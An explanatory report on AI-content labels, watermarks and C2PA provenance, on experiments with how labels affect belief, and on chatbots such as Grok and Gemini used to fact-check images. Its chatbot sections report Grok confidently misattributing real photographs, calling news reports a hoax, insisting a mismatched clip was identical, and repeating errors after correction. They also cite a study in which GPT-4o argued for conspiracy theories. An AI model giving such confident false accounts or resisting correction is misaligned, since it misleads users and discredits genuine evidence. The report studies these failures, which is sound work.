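Many synthetic posts have no label. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded 17 images and videos from ten popular AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in September 2026. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%), although 15 of the 17 files carried a signal that free checking tools could read. The researchers also examined 500 recent public posts by eye. Searches on risky subjects such as war and floods turned up 43 realistic fakes, of which only 14 (33%) had a label.

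A generator adds a watermark by making small changes to the pixels of an image or the sound in an audio file. People don't notice the changes, but software designed for that watermark can detect them. Google's SynthID works this way, and OpenAI now adds it to images and audio from its tools. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), a watermark is more likely than data attached to the file to survive a screenshot, but it holds less information.

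A signed provenance record holds much more. The main standard is C2PA, named after the industry group behind it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. In outline, it works like this:

1. A camera or program writes down how it made the file, such as the device or AI model, the time and any edits.
2. It calculates a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the picture.
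3. It signs the statements and the fingerprint with a secret key.
4. A viewer's software uses the signer's public certificate to check who signed the record, then recalculates the fingerprint to check that the picture is still the same.

Both AI generators and cameras can produce these records. PhotoWorkout reports that in May 2026 Canon launched a system in which two of its professional cameras sign each photograph as they take it, with the news agency Reuters as the pilot partner.

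OpenAI's public verification tool checks an uploaded file for a watermark and a C2PA record. If it finds either, the file was generated by OpenAI's tools or exported from them. OpenAI warns that a match does not show that the content is accurate, unedited or in the right context. If the tool finds neither, the result is inconclusive.

| Tool | What it can show | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Visible label | Someone declared, or a platform detected, the use of AI | Often missing, sometimes wrong |
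| Watermark | A particular company's AI tool made or processed the file | Not every generator adds one; editing can damage it |
| Signed record | Who signed the file, what they stated about it, and whether it has changed since | Easy to remove; the statements may be false |

### Why only a positive record can clear a real photograph

Finding a watermark is much stronger evidence than not finding one. Suppose half of all synthetic images still contain a readable watermark when they reach a viewer, and detection software wrongly reports a watermark in 1 of every 10,000 real images. If the software finds a watermark, a viewer who thought the image had a 50% chance of being synthetic should become almost certain that AI was involved, because that result is 5,000 times as likely for a synthetic image as for a real one. If it finds nothing, the chance that the image is synthetic falls only from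 50% to 33%.

Even that fall is too large for a picture meant to deceive. A forger can choose a generator that adds no watermark, and if every forger did so, finding no watermark would leave the viewer as undecided as before.

The absence of a provenance record is just as uninformative, because platforms often remove these records. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own test posts, most of the original provenance signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still detect. An ordinary photograph and a synthetic one may therefore both reach viewers without a record.

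Even when a watermark is detected, viewers still need to know what the AI tool changed, because someone may have used it to make a small edit to a real photograph. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) also warns of attacks that make authentic media look synthetic. A politician could use such an attack to discredit a genuine video.

Defenders of a real photograph therefore need positive evidence that it is authentic, such as a record signed by the camera or by a news agency that checked the picture. Such a record, even when valid, can document how the file was made but cannot verify that the event happened, as *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) points out. For example, a camera will sign a photograph of a staged scene or of a fake displayed on a screen.

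Provenance records are not yet secure enough to settle a serious dispute. *Media Integrity and Authentication* notes that even a valid record may contain arbitrary statements, which someone may have added by re-signing the file. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found that the C2PA specifications do not meet their own security goals. They advise against relying on the standard yet for journalism or legal evidence. For now, a signature from Reuters is useful mainly because Reuters would risk its reputation by signing something false.

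Camera records could also make viewers more suspicious of photographs without them. Most witnesses do not carry a professional Canon camera, so viewers might doubt their photographs even when they are genuine.

### Labels about process and labels about harm

A label can describe how someone made an image ("AI-generated") or warn that it may deceive ("misleading"). In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) call these process labels and harm labels, and compare them in two experiments. In October 2023, each of 3,223 Americans saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had already found misleading. Some saw the post without a label, and others saw it with one of four labels. After a short unrelated task, everyone rated how much they believed the post's main claims.

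The "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, "False" by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27. These effects are small. An effect of 0.14 means that about 56% of people who saw the "AI-generated" label believed the claim less than the average person who saw no label.

In December 2023 the researchers showed similar posts to another 4,356 people and varied the two kinds of information separately. A label stating that the image was AI-generated and could mislead lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations. Each part reduced belief, but neither made the other more effective. In both experiments, the plain "AI-generated" label had no clear effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post.

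Every image in these experiments was synthetic and misleading, so any label that made people more sceptical would have looked successful. Researchers also need to test true claims and real photographs to find out whether labels help people judge claims correctly.

### Labels on true claims and real photographs

For *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues showed 24 news posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union in April 2025. Half the posts used real photographs and half used AI images. In each half, the claims were evenly split between true and false.

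One group saw no labels. Another saw an "AI-Generated" label on every AI image and on nothing else. In a third group, one in three images was mislabelled, because some AI images had no label and some real photographs had one. Participants decided whether each claim was true.

The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the group that saw none. The changes are rough estimates calculated from the researchers' published statistical model.

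| Post | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|
| AI image, false claim | About 3 points more |
| AI image, true claim | About 5 points fewer |
| Real photograph, false claim | About 3 points fewer |
| Real photograph, true claim | No clear change |

Labels helped people reject false claims with AI images, but made them more sceptical of true claims with AI images and more receptive to false claims with real photographs. Overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, though this difference was barely statistically significant.

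Participants seem to have used the label as a shortcut for judging whether the claim was true. They continued to do so when some labels were wrong, and were then more likely to believe false claims with unlabelled AI images. Yet even in the group whose labels were all correct, 48.9% thought that some real photographs had been wrongly labelled. The question may have suggested this answer, but people seem to use a labelling system even when they doubt it.

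The shortcut may be rational. If AI images in someone's feed usually accompany false stories, an "AI-generated" label is a reasonable clue that a story is false. In this experiment the label was useless as a clue, because the researchers paired AI images with true and false claims equally often. They could not find enough AI images with true claims on fact-checking sites, so they rewrote the captions of false posts to make them true. Outside the experiment, the shortcut may work better for now, but it will become less useful as more people illustrate true stories with AI.

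Other experiments also found that labels reduce belief in true claims. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people in which labels on AI images lowered belief in political news posts even when the claims were true. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found the same for headlines among 4,976 people in the US and UK. Their participants assumed "AI-generated" meant that AI had done all the work, not that the headline was false.

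Lin and Zhang studied the effect of an AI disclosure label on 433 people who read science posts. The label made correct information less credible and, according to the press release *AI disclosure labels may do more harm than good* (2026), made false information more credible. The second effect conflicts with the results for false claims with AI images, perhaps because text gives readers no picture to distrust. One experiment is not enough to show that labels generally make false science posts more credible.

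### Labels on articles and arguments

The best sample comes from a study of text, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025). It surveyed 3,861 people drawn at random from addresses across Great Britain in mid-2024, so its results should represent the public better than results from volunteers. Participants read an article about giving everyone a basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with a notice that ChatGPT had generated it. Because the notice came last, it worked more like a correction than a warning.

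The notice lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. It also made people less interested in the policy, but had no clear effect on their support for it or on their general concern about misinformation. The notice lowered perceived accuracy less among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, though the researchers had expected the explanation to make them more sceptical.

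In a similar experiment, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans messages about public policies (*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 2026). Messages with an AI label were as persuasive as the same messages without one.

These results resemble the effect of the Nancy Pelosi deepfake, which lowered opinions of her among viewers who doubted it was real, but they don't show the same failure to correct a belief. A good argument for a basic income is equally good whether a person or a program wrote it, so readers have little reason to change their minds when they learn its origin. By contrast, a video of an official confessing loses almost all its value as evidence if AI generated it.

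### The effect on unlabelled images

Pennycook and colleagues showed in 2020 that fact-checking labels on some headlines made people trust the unlabelled ones more, which is known as the implied truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that the effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested this effect with images. In April 2025, 877 Instagram users in Germany each saw 12 posts, half with real photographs and half with AI-generated or AI-altered images. In two of the three groups, half of the AI images carried a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants rated whether the event in each picture had happened.

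On a scale from 0 to 1, both labels lowered belief in the labelled images by about 0.09, or 0.27 to 0.28 standard deviations. Seeing labels also raised belief in unlabelled images by 0.019, about a fifth of the size of that drop. The "Misleading" label was no more effective than the other label, but its small print also mentioned AI, so the comparison does not cleanly separate the effect of warning that an image may mislead from the effect of saying how it was made.

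By these figures, labels would reduce average belief in fakes if they covered more than about 17% of them, the level at which the drop in belief in labelled fakes cancels out the rise for unlabelled ones. Rijsbosch and colleagues found higher coverage, 33%, for realistic fakes on risky subjects. However, the calculation assumes that the spillover stays the same however many fakes are labelled. It also treats all fakes as equally harmful, but the people who remove signals from their files may be the most determined to deceive.

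The spillover can also do good. Pawelczyk and colleagues found a clear increase in belief for real photographs (0.024) but not for unlabelled AI images (0.011), though the study was too small to show that the two increases differed. All the real photographs showed events that had happened, so people who trusted them more were making fewer false positives. The same increase would do harm if the photographs had false captions, as they often do in posts that attract corrective notes on X. In an experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, labels made posts that paired real photographs with false captions more believable.

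### How a good detector mislabels real photographs

Platforms could label more fakes by using detection software instead of waiting for a declaration or a watermark. But, as with suspicious viewers, even a low false-positive rate produces many errors when most images are real.

Suppose that 5% of 10,000 images are synthetic. A detector catches 95% of the synthetic images and wrongly flags 2% of the real ones.

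| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Real | 190 | 9,310 | 9,500 |
| Total | 665 | 9,335 | 10,000 |

Of the 665 flags, 190 (29%) are wrong. If the platform labeled every flagged image, it would tell viewers to distrust those 190 genuine photographs. If only 0.5% of the images were synthetic, about 81% of the flags from an equally accurate detector would be wrong. To keep wrong flags to 5% of all flags in the original example, the platform could mislabel only 25 real images, a false-positive rate of about 0.26%.

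A platform could require stronger evidence before adding a label, but it would miss more fakes. Rijsbosch and colleagues describe a compromise on YouTube, where creators can remove labels that come from the company's new internal detection system but not those based on more reliable signals. This lets photographers remove mistaken labels, but people who post fakes can also remove accurate ones.

### Meta's "Made with AI" label

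In 2024 Meta labelled images "Made with AI", and users complained that it was putting the label on real photographs. Meta then hurriedly changed the wording to "AI info", according to Höltervennhoff and colleagues. Viewers can follow the new label to further details.

The old wording is especially misleading for a real photograph edited with AI. Altay and Gilardi's results suggest that many viewers would assume AI had made the whole picture. In *Unspectacular Feed*, LeeYouk (2026) interviewed a magazine producer who had used AI to extend images to fit a page layout. The producer had not disclosed these edits because they seemed too minor, and also worried that an AI label would make viewers assume the whole post was AI-generated and scroll past.

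The "AI info" label avoids a false statement by giving less information. A viewer who doesn't follow the link can't tell from the label whether an image is a retouched portrait or an invented event. People who had already dismissed a real photograph because of the old label also may not have changed their minds when the wording changed.

### Tests of fuller provenance displays

Showing how an image was made might prevent such misunderstandings, but viewers can misread a detailed record too. In 2023, Feng and colleagues tested displays resembling C2PA records. According to a summary by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, participants confused the credibility of the provenance display with that of the media. A genuine photograph may have an incomplete record or an invalid signature, and a valid record may accompany a false claim.

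LeeYouk's *Unspectacular Feed* is a prototype that shows which parts of an image AI altered, how and why, along with the creator's past disclosures and a detector's result. Fifteen people used it to assess nine posts about the conflict between the United States and Iran. They consulted the disclosures and became more aware of partial AI editing. Approving of a picture's disclosure did not consistently lead them to trust what the picture showed, which suggests that some viewers can judge an image's origin separately from its truth when given enough information. However, a study of fifteen people asked to assess posts is limited evidence of how millions of people respond while scrolling.

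In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), participants found more detailed labels clearer, more informative and more trustworthy, and engaged with the images as much as before. But LeeYouk cites a study in which detailed disclosures led news readers to check sources more often and trust the news less. Creators may hesitate to provide such detail, even when they use AI honestly.

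None of these studies tested whether a camera's signed record restores belief in a real photograph after someone has called it fake. YouTube already shows a "Captured with a camera" notice on some videos with C2PA records, but puts it in the description, where many viewers won't see it.

### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and a four-month grace period for AI systems already on the market ended on 2 December. Providers of generative AI must now put machine-readable marks on their systems' output, and anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must visibly disclose it. The Act's definition of deepfakes includes realistic fakes of objects, places and events as well as people. Violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue.

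The duty to disclose deepfakes does not apply to people acting in a purely personal capacity, which may exempt many of those who post them. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks to society. It lists prominent labels as one way to do so but does not directly require them.

California's AI Transparency Act applies to AI providers with more than a million monthly users. They must embed hidden marks in the images, video and audio they generate, let users add a visible label, and offer a free public tool for checking files.

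These laws should lead to more watermarks and labels, but they do little for someone whose genuine video has been called a fake, because the duties apply to synthetic media. China's rules, in force since September 2025, address part of this problem. Pawelczyk and colleagues note that the rules include penalties for labelling human-made content as AI-generated.

### Rules for better labels

The experiments support some changes to labels, but nobody has fully tested any of the rules below on photographs and videos.

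| Rule | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| State what AI did, such as "AI extended the background" | Partly tested: people prefer detailed labels, but may not judge claims any better with them |
| Separate origin from truth, such as "AI image; the event is confirmed" | Partly tested: labels that give both kinds of information reduce belief in misleading AI images, but researchers have not tried them on true claims |
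| Mark verified real items as well as synthetic ones | Tested on headlines, not on photographs |
| Show whether a label comes from the creator, a watermark or a detector | Effect on belief untested |
| Tell viewers when a label was wrong | Untested |

Labelling verified items is promising because it could reduce both kinds of error. Pawelczyk and colleagues report that when Pennycook's team added "Verified" labels to some headlines, the implied truth effect disappeared. People no longer had reason to think that an unlabelled headline had passed a check. A label on a photograph would have to specify what was verified. "Unaltered camera image" could be accurate even if the caption were false, so it is a different claim from "event confirmed by two witnesses".

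The case for telling people that a label was wrong rests on experiments with other kinds of retraction. If a platform quietly deletes a false "AI-generated" label, people who already saw it never receive a correction. The platform could instead notify everyone who viewed the post while it was labeled, show them the picture again and explain how it knows the picture is real.

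## Chatbots as fact-checkers of images and video

People can ask a chatbot where an unlabeled photograph came from, as some did in March 2026 with an aerial photograph of graves in Minab, the Iranian city where missiles had struck a school. *The Guardian* described more than 60 fresh graves in the photograph. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1493* records that Google's Gemini and X's Grok attributed it to disasters in Turkey and Indonesia. Researchers confirmed with satellite imagery that it showed Minab.

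The photograph was not especially hard to trace. In *Mass burial of students in Iran*, the Indian fact-checking site Alt News traced it to a post by Iran's foreign minister. Alt News also found that Reuters had published the picture on 2 March with a caption naming Minab, and used Google Maps to match the location in the picture to the city's cemetery. An Indian lawyer had wrongly corrected a politician who shared the picture, writing that it showed Indonesia during the pandemic, in a post that drew more than 600,000 views. It isn't clear whether the lawyer had asked a chatbot.

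A viewer who wrongly believes the photograph shows Jakarta still thinks it is real, but dismisses it as evidence of the burials in Minab, much as if someone had called it AI-generated. Grok also made the opposite error. Full Fact found that it and one Gemini model mistook a fake picture of an Iranian children's funeral for a real one.

Grok was also wrong about the school. *AI on the frontlines*, from the European Broadcasting Union, summarises a report by the Spanish broadcaster RTVE, which social media users had accused of publishing a fake image of the ruins. The image was real, but Grok attributed it to a 2021 attack in Kabul. RTVE reported that Grok repeated the error for hours and called the media reports a hoax, while accepting posts from disinformation accounts that offered no evidence.

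*Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* (Chandra, 2026) collected Grok's replies about a video of the same school. Some replies placed the video in Peshawar in 2014, others in Kabul in 2021, and later ones correctly in Minab. One of the Peshawar replies also denied that any Iranian school had been struck.

### Why people ask anyway

Chatbots reply quickly. *Fact-check?* examined requests that X users sent to Grok in January and February 2026, and the median reply took 59 seconds. Only 3.3% of the posts they asked about displayed a Community Note, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok.

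Grok can also confirm that a post is true, which Community Notes cannot. X's rules keep a note hidden if its author marks the post as "not misleading". Volunteers wrote 2,981 such notes on the questioned posts, and X displayed none of them. When Grok gave a clear verdict, it rated 51.4% of the posts true. If those verdicts are roughly right, about half of the posts people questioned were accurate, and a chatbot may be the only tool on X that can confirm it.

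Most of these requests were about written claims, though. Only about 5% of the answered requests asked whether an image or video was authentic, so Grok's overall record is weak evidence of how well it checks images and video.

### Hundreds of answers about one video

The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, measured how much Grok's answers about a single video varied. In June 2025, during an earlier war between Israel and Iran, an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport reached 6.8 million views on X. According to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), users tagged Grok under the post 353 times, and it replied 312 times.

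Before a Community Note appeared, 31% of Grok's replies about the video said it showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute. Some replies placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and some cited writing in the video that read "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", although the only writing in it was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

That figure describes a 2025 version of Grok, but the method is still useful because contradictory answers reveal errors even when nobody knows the truth. If 31% of replies call a video real and 69% do not, at least 31% must be wrong. A user who asks only once cannot see the contradiction and may treat a confident reply as settled.

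Grok began citing the note within a minute of the note's first known appearance, and cited it 67 times to explain that the video was fake. Grok's answers improved, though a few still described the footage as real.

### How a chatbot reaches a confident wrong answer

Companies don't publish every step their chatbots take, but the documented mistakes suggest roughly this sequence:

1. The model picks out general features of the picture, such as rows of graves seen from above.
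2. It looks for an event that fits those features and the wording of the question, using its training data, web pages and social media posts.
3. It finds a well-documented event of the same kind, such as pandemic burials in Indonesia.
4. It names that event as the origin and may link to a genuine article about it.

The article shows that the event happened, but not that the picture comes from it. When a user asked for proof that the school video came from Peshawar, Grok linked to a 2014 NBC News broadcast. Chandra found that the broadcast's footage looked nothing like the video. When another user pointed out the mismatch, Grok replied that the two were identical.

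The same process can make a fake look real. In June 2025 Grok accepted an AI-generated video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv as real, relying on accurate reports from CNN and other outlets that missiles had hit Israel. A fake of a real event will match the news, while a genuine picture from a place few journalists have reached may match an older event better.

The wording of a question can also affect a chatbot's answer. ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation* (2026), from the organisation behind the Persian fact-checking site Factnameh, describes an AI-generated video of missiles raining down. In English, Grok called it real footage of strikes on Israel, and in Arabic it linked the video to Gaza. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told ASL19 that Grok guesses what an image shows partly from the words of the question.

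False posts can also influence a chatbot's answer. RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* reports that Grok attributed the school footage to Kabul while X users were claiming the strike had never happened. Someone who reads such a post and then Grok's reply may think two sources agree, when the reply may only repeat the post.

Training rewards models for guessing instead of admitting that they don't know, according to OpenAI research cited by RTÉ.

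A reverse image search instead compares the picture with pictures already online and returns the matches. If the Minab photograph had come from Jakarta in 2020, a search might have found a copy from 2020, and anyone could have compared the two. One copy older than the supposed event is enough to refute a caption. Finding no older copy is weaker evidence, since the search may not cover the page where the picture first appeared.

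A watermark check looks only for a signal from a particular company's generator and ignores the scene and any earlier copies. RTVE used Google's SynthID detector to show that Google's AI had created the picture of a bloodied schoolbag posted by an Iranian embassy. Such a check could not have settled whether the graves were in Minab or Jakarta, because a real photograph of either place would lack a watermark.

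### What the 2026 tests found

In January, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, published a test of whether chatbots could recognize fake videos made with OpenAI's generator Sora. With the visible watermarks removed, Grok failed to identify the videos as AI-generated in 95% of its answers, ChatGPT in 92.5% and Gemini in 78%. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* adds that the test used 20 videos and presumably Grok 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

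These failure rates are high, but the test used only 20 videos, all fake. It therefore doesn't measure how often chatbots dismiss genuine media, which was the error in the Minab case. The results may also be out of date for newer models. Chatbots do well at some kinds of image checking. Kim, Kim and colleagues found that the best models now beat young adults at the easier task of spotting AI-generated portraits.

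Full Fact has tested chatbots on real news. Beginning in February 2026, its reporters asked several models a neutral question just before publishing each fact-check, and again afterwards. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4. In five months the reporters recorded 39 major errors, some involving several models. Of the 33 errors made before publication, 27 concerned pictures or video.

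| Error about a picture or video | Number |
|---|---|
| Took a fake or altered item as real | 14 |
| Gave real material the wrong place, date or event | 10 |
| Took a video game or television scene as real footage | 2 |
| Called real footage AI-generated | 1 |

Full Fact does not report how many questions the models answered correctly, so these numbers are not error rates. It also checks mostly false claims, which gave the chatbots few chances to dismiss something genuine. In the only such case, Gemini 3.1 Pro called footage of a 2020 market fire AI-generated, and it repeated the mistake after Full Fact published its article.

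Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and reported that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company tested them later. Google's test may have been easier because Full Fact's articles were already online by then. OpenAI also objected to the use of the developer channel, and to questions that linked to social media posts instead of including the image or video file. Many people do share links when they ask about posts, but a model that can't open the file has to rely on the text around it.

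Publishing a fact-check often helped. Every model that had accepted a fake picture of a broken Ryanair window as real gave the right answer once the fact-check was online. Two Gemini models still accepted a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II mission, but a third Gemini model and Grok used Full Fact's article to identify it as fake. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) also found accurate Grok replies that cited Factnameh and other professional fact-checkers.

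Chatbots seem to be better at repeating an existing fact-check than at checking a new image themselves. This would also explain why they do better with written propaganda. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026), reporters and NewsGuard researchers asked popular chatbots 30 questions about false stories from China, Iran and Russia. NPR judged that the chatbots did surprisingly well. The stories had first appeared one to eight months earlier, which left time for others to debunk them.

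Chatbots therefore still depend on people who verify pictures. AI programs can now help write Community Notes, but more notes could worsen the shortage of human ratings. If Grok then cites an AI-written note, the only independent check comes from the human raters.

None of these tests gives a current error rate for the pictures people ask chatbots about. A test that did would need similar numbers of real and fake items, all too new for anyone to have published a fact-check. It would also need to report separately how often chatbots call real items fake and how often they accept fakes as real.

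### What a chatbot's verdict does to belief

Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* describes a 2026 experiment in which 291 Americans trusted fact-checks labelled as coming from AI about as much as those from people. Renault, Mosleh and Rand report in *@Grok Is This True?* that chatbots' fact-checks improve the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional ones do.

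A wrong verdict can do harm for the same reason. *Artificial intelligence is ineffective and potentially harmful for fact checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested an early version of ChatGPT. Participants saw 40 political headlines, half of them true, and ChatGPT had marked each as true, false or unsure (PsyPost, *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines*). When it wrongly marked a true headline as false, people believed the headline less. When it was unsure about a false headline, they believed it more. Overall, the verdicts did not help people tell true headlines from false ones.

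The model is long out of date, so its error rate no longer matters, but people may still respond to a wrong verdict this way. In June 2025, California governor Gavin Newsom posted a real photograph of National Guard members sleeping on a floor. NPR's *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts* (2025) reports that ChatGPT told some users the photograph was fake, and people then accused Newsom of sharing a fake image. The forensics researcher Hany Farid, whose team authenticated the photograph, told NPR that people submit pictures that don't fit the story they want to tell.

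An accurate chatbot can help people judge one picture without making them better at judging the next. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people for a month. Participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or AI-generated, then discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o for up to nine rounds. With its help, their accuracy rose by 21% on average. In the fourth week, their accuracy on new items without help was 15.3% lower than at the start, mainly because they had become worse at spotting fakes.

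Participants may have come to rely on the chatbot, as the researchers suggest. But each person judged only a few new items per session, so the size of the decline is uncertain. The researchers also removed six of their original 55 items because the chatbot had misjudged them, so the study can't show what happens when people rely on a chatbot that is sometimes wrong.

### After a chatbot withdraws its verdict

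A chatbot may repeat a wrong answer when users challenge it. RTÉ reports that Grok attributed a real video of fire running along a Tehran street to a 2017 wildfire in California. Users supplied footage of the California fire for comparison, and X's head of product told Grok to revise its answer in line with a Community Note, but Grok still named California.

Other models behave similarly in experiments. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) found that models seldom retract a wrong answer unprompted, even when they can recognise the error if asked separately. *Not One Belief* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on trivia questions. Of 81 answers that were still wrong after the researchers asked once more, further repetition corrected two and a new chat corrected none. Supplying the right answer corrected 75% to 95%. Asking a chatbot "are you sure?" is therefore a poor way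 to check its answer, and a user who needs the chatbot doesn't have the right answer to supply.

Grok eventually corrected its answer about the school footage, and its reply to users who accused it of lying was that it was "just updating on verification". But according to the Catalan newspaper Ara (2026), Grok's correction of its false claim that a video from the news agency EFE was from Kabul did not go viral, while the original claim kept circulating.

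No published experiment seems to have tested what people believe after a chatbot calls a genuine picture fake and then withdraws the verdict. The closest evidence concerns conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a theory they were unsure about, then assigned them to talk with a version of GPT-4o that argued for or against it. Those who heard arguments for it then learned that the AI had misled them and had a second conversation, which rebutted its false claims. The table shows the average change from people's initial belief, on a scale from 0 to 100.

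| | Safeguards removed (1,092 people) | Standard version (814 people) |
|---|---|---|
| AI argued for the theory | +13.6 | +11.9 |
| The same people after the correction | −5.8 | −3.2 |
| AI argued against the theory from the start | −12.1 | −12.9 |

The correction more than reversed the increase in belief. But it also gave people new reasons to reject the theory, so comparing their final belief with their original belief may overstate how well it undid the false claims. People who heard only arguments against the theory ended up believing it less than those who were corrected, by about 6 points in the first experiment and 10 in the second. Some of the false belief may therefore have survived the correction, although the two kinds of conversation differed too much for a precise comparison.

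This correction was also unusually thorough, since it came immediately, admitted the deception and answered each false claim. Grok's later replies about Minab often went to different users from the ones it had misled. The participants here also had to give up a false theory rather than regain trust in a real photograph.

### What chatbots could do differently

A chatbot could decline to name an image's origin when its only evidence is a general resemblance. In 2025, when NPR sent several chatbots images supposedly from the war between Israel and Iran, Anthropic's Claude replied that it couldn't authenticate them. ChatGPT and Gemini correctly said that one image wasn't from that war, but attributed it to the wrong military operations.

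A model that can abstain may withhold answers it would have got right. When *Not One Belief* gave its small model the option to abstain, the model did so on 94% of the questions it had kept getting wrong, but also on 62% of those it had kept getting right. If a chatbot that would be right about 70 of 100 pictures abstained at those rates, it would give answers for about 28 pictures and be right about roughly 27. Its answers would be far more reliable, but it would give no answer for the other 72 pictures.

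Those people still need a useful answer, especially since ChatGPT's "unsure" verdicts made false headlines more believable. The chatbot could describe what is visible, such as signs, uniforms or landmarks, and say what evidence would settle the question. For the graves, it could have said that it had found no earlier copy of the picture and suggested comparing it with satellite images of Minab's cemetery.

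When a chatbot names the origin of a picture, it should show the matching picture, with its date and publisher, beside the one the user asked about. *Fact-check?* found that only 30.4% of Grok's answers named or linked to a source, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches. The match matters because a named source may show something else, as in the Peshawar reply, where a user who followed the link could see that the footage was different. If the chatbot can't find a matching copy, it should not present a similar event as the source.

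Verdicts should also be consistent. A platform could keep one record for each picture, with its current verdict and the evidence for it, and use that record whenever someone asks about a copy, in any language. This would end contradictions like those over the airport video, but it could also give everyone the same wrong answer. The verdict would have to stay provisional until the evidence was strong, and the platform should review it when new evidence appears, such as a published fact-check.

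Such a record would make it possible to tell people when a verdict changes. X already knows who asked Grok about a picture and which reply each person received. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) studied 169,137 exchanges from spring 2025 and found that Grok's replies rarely reached many people beyond the user who had asked. Notifying the users who asked would therefore reach much of the direct audience, though not people who saw a screenshot or heard the claim elsewhere. As with a wrong label, the notice should include the picture and the evidence. X should also attach the correction to every earlier reply, so that anyone who follows a link to the old verdict sees it.
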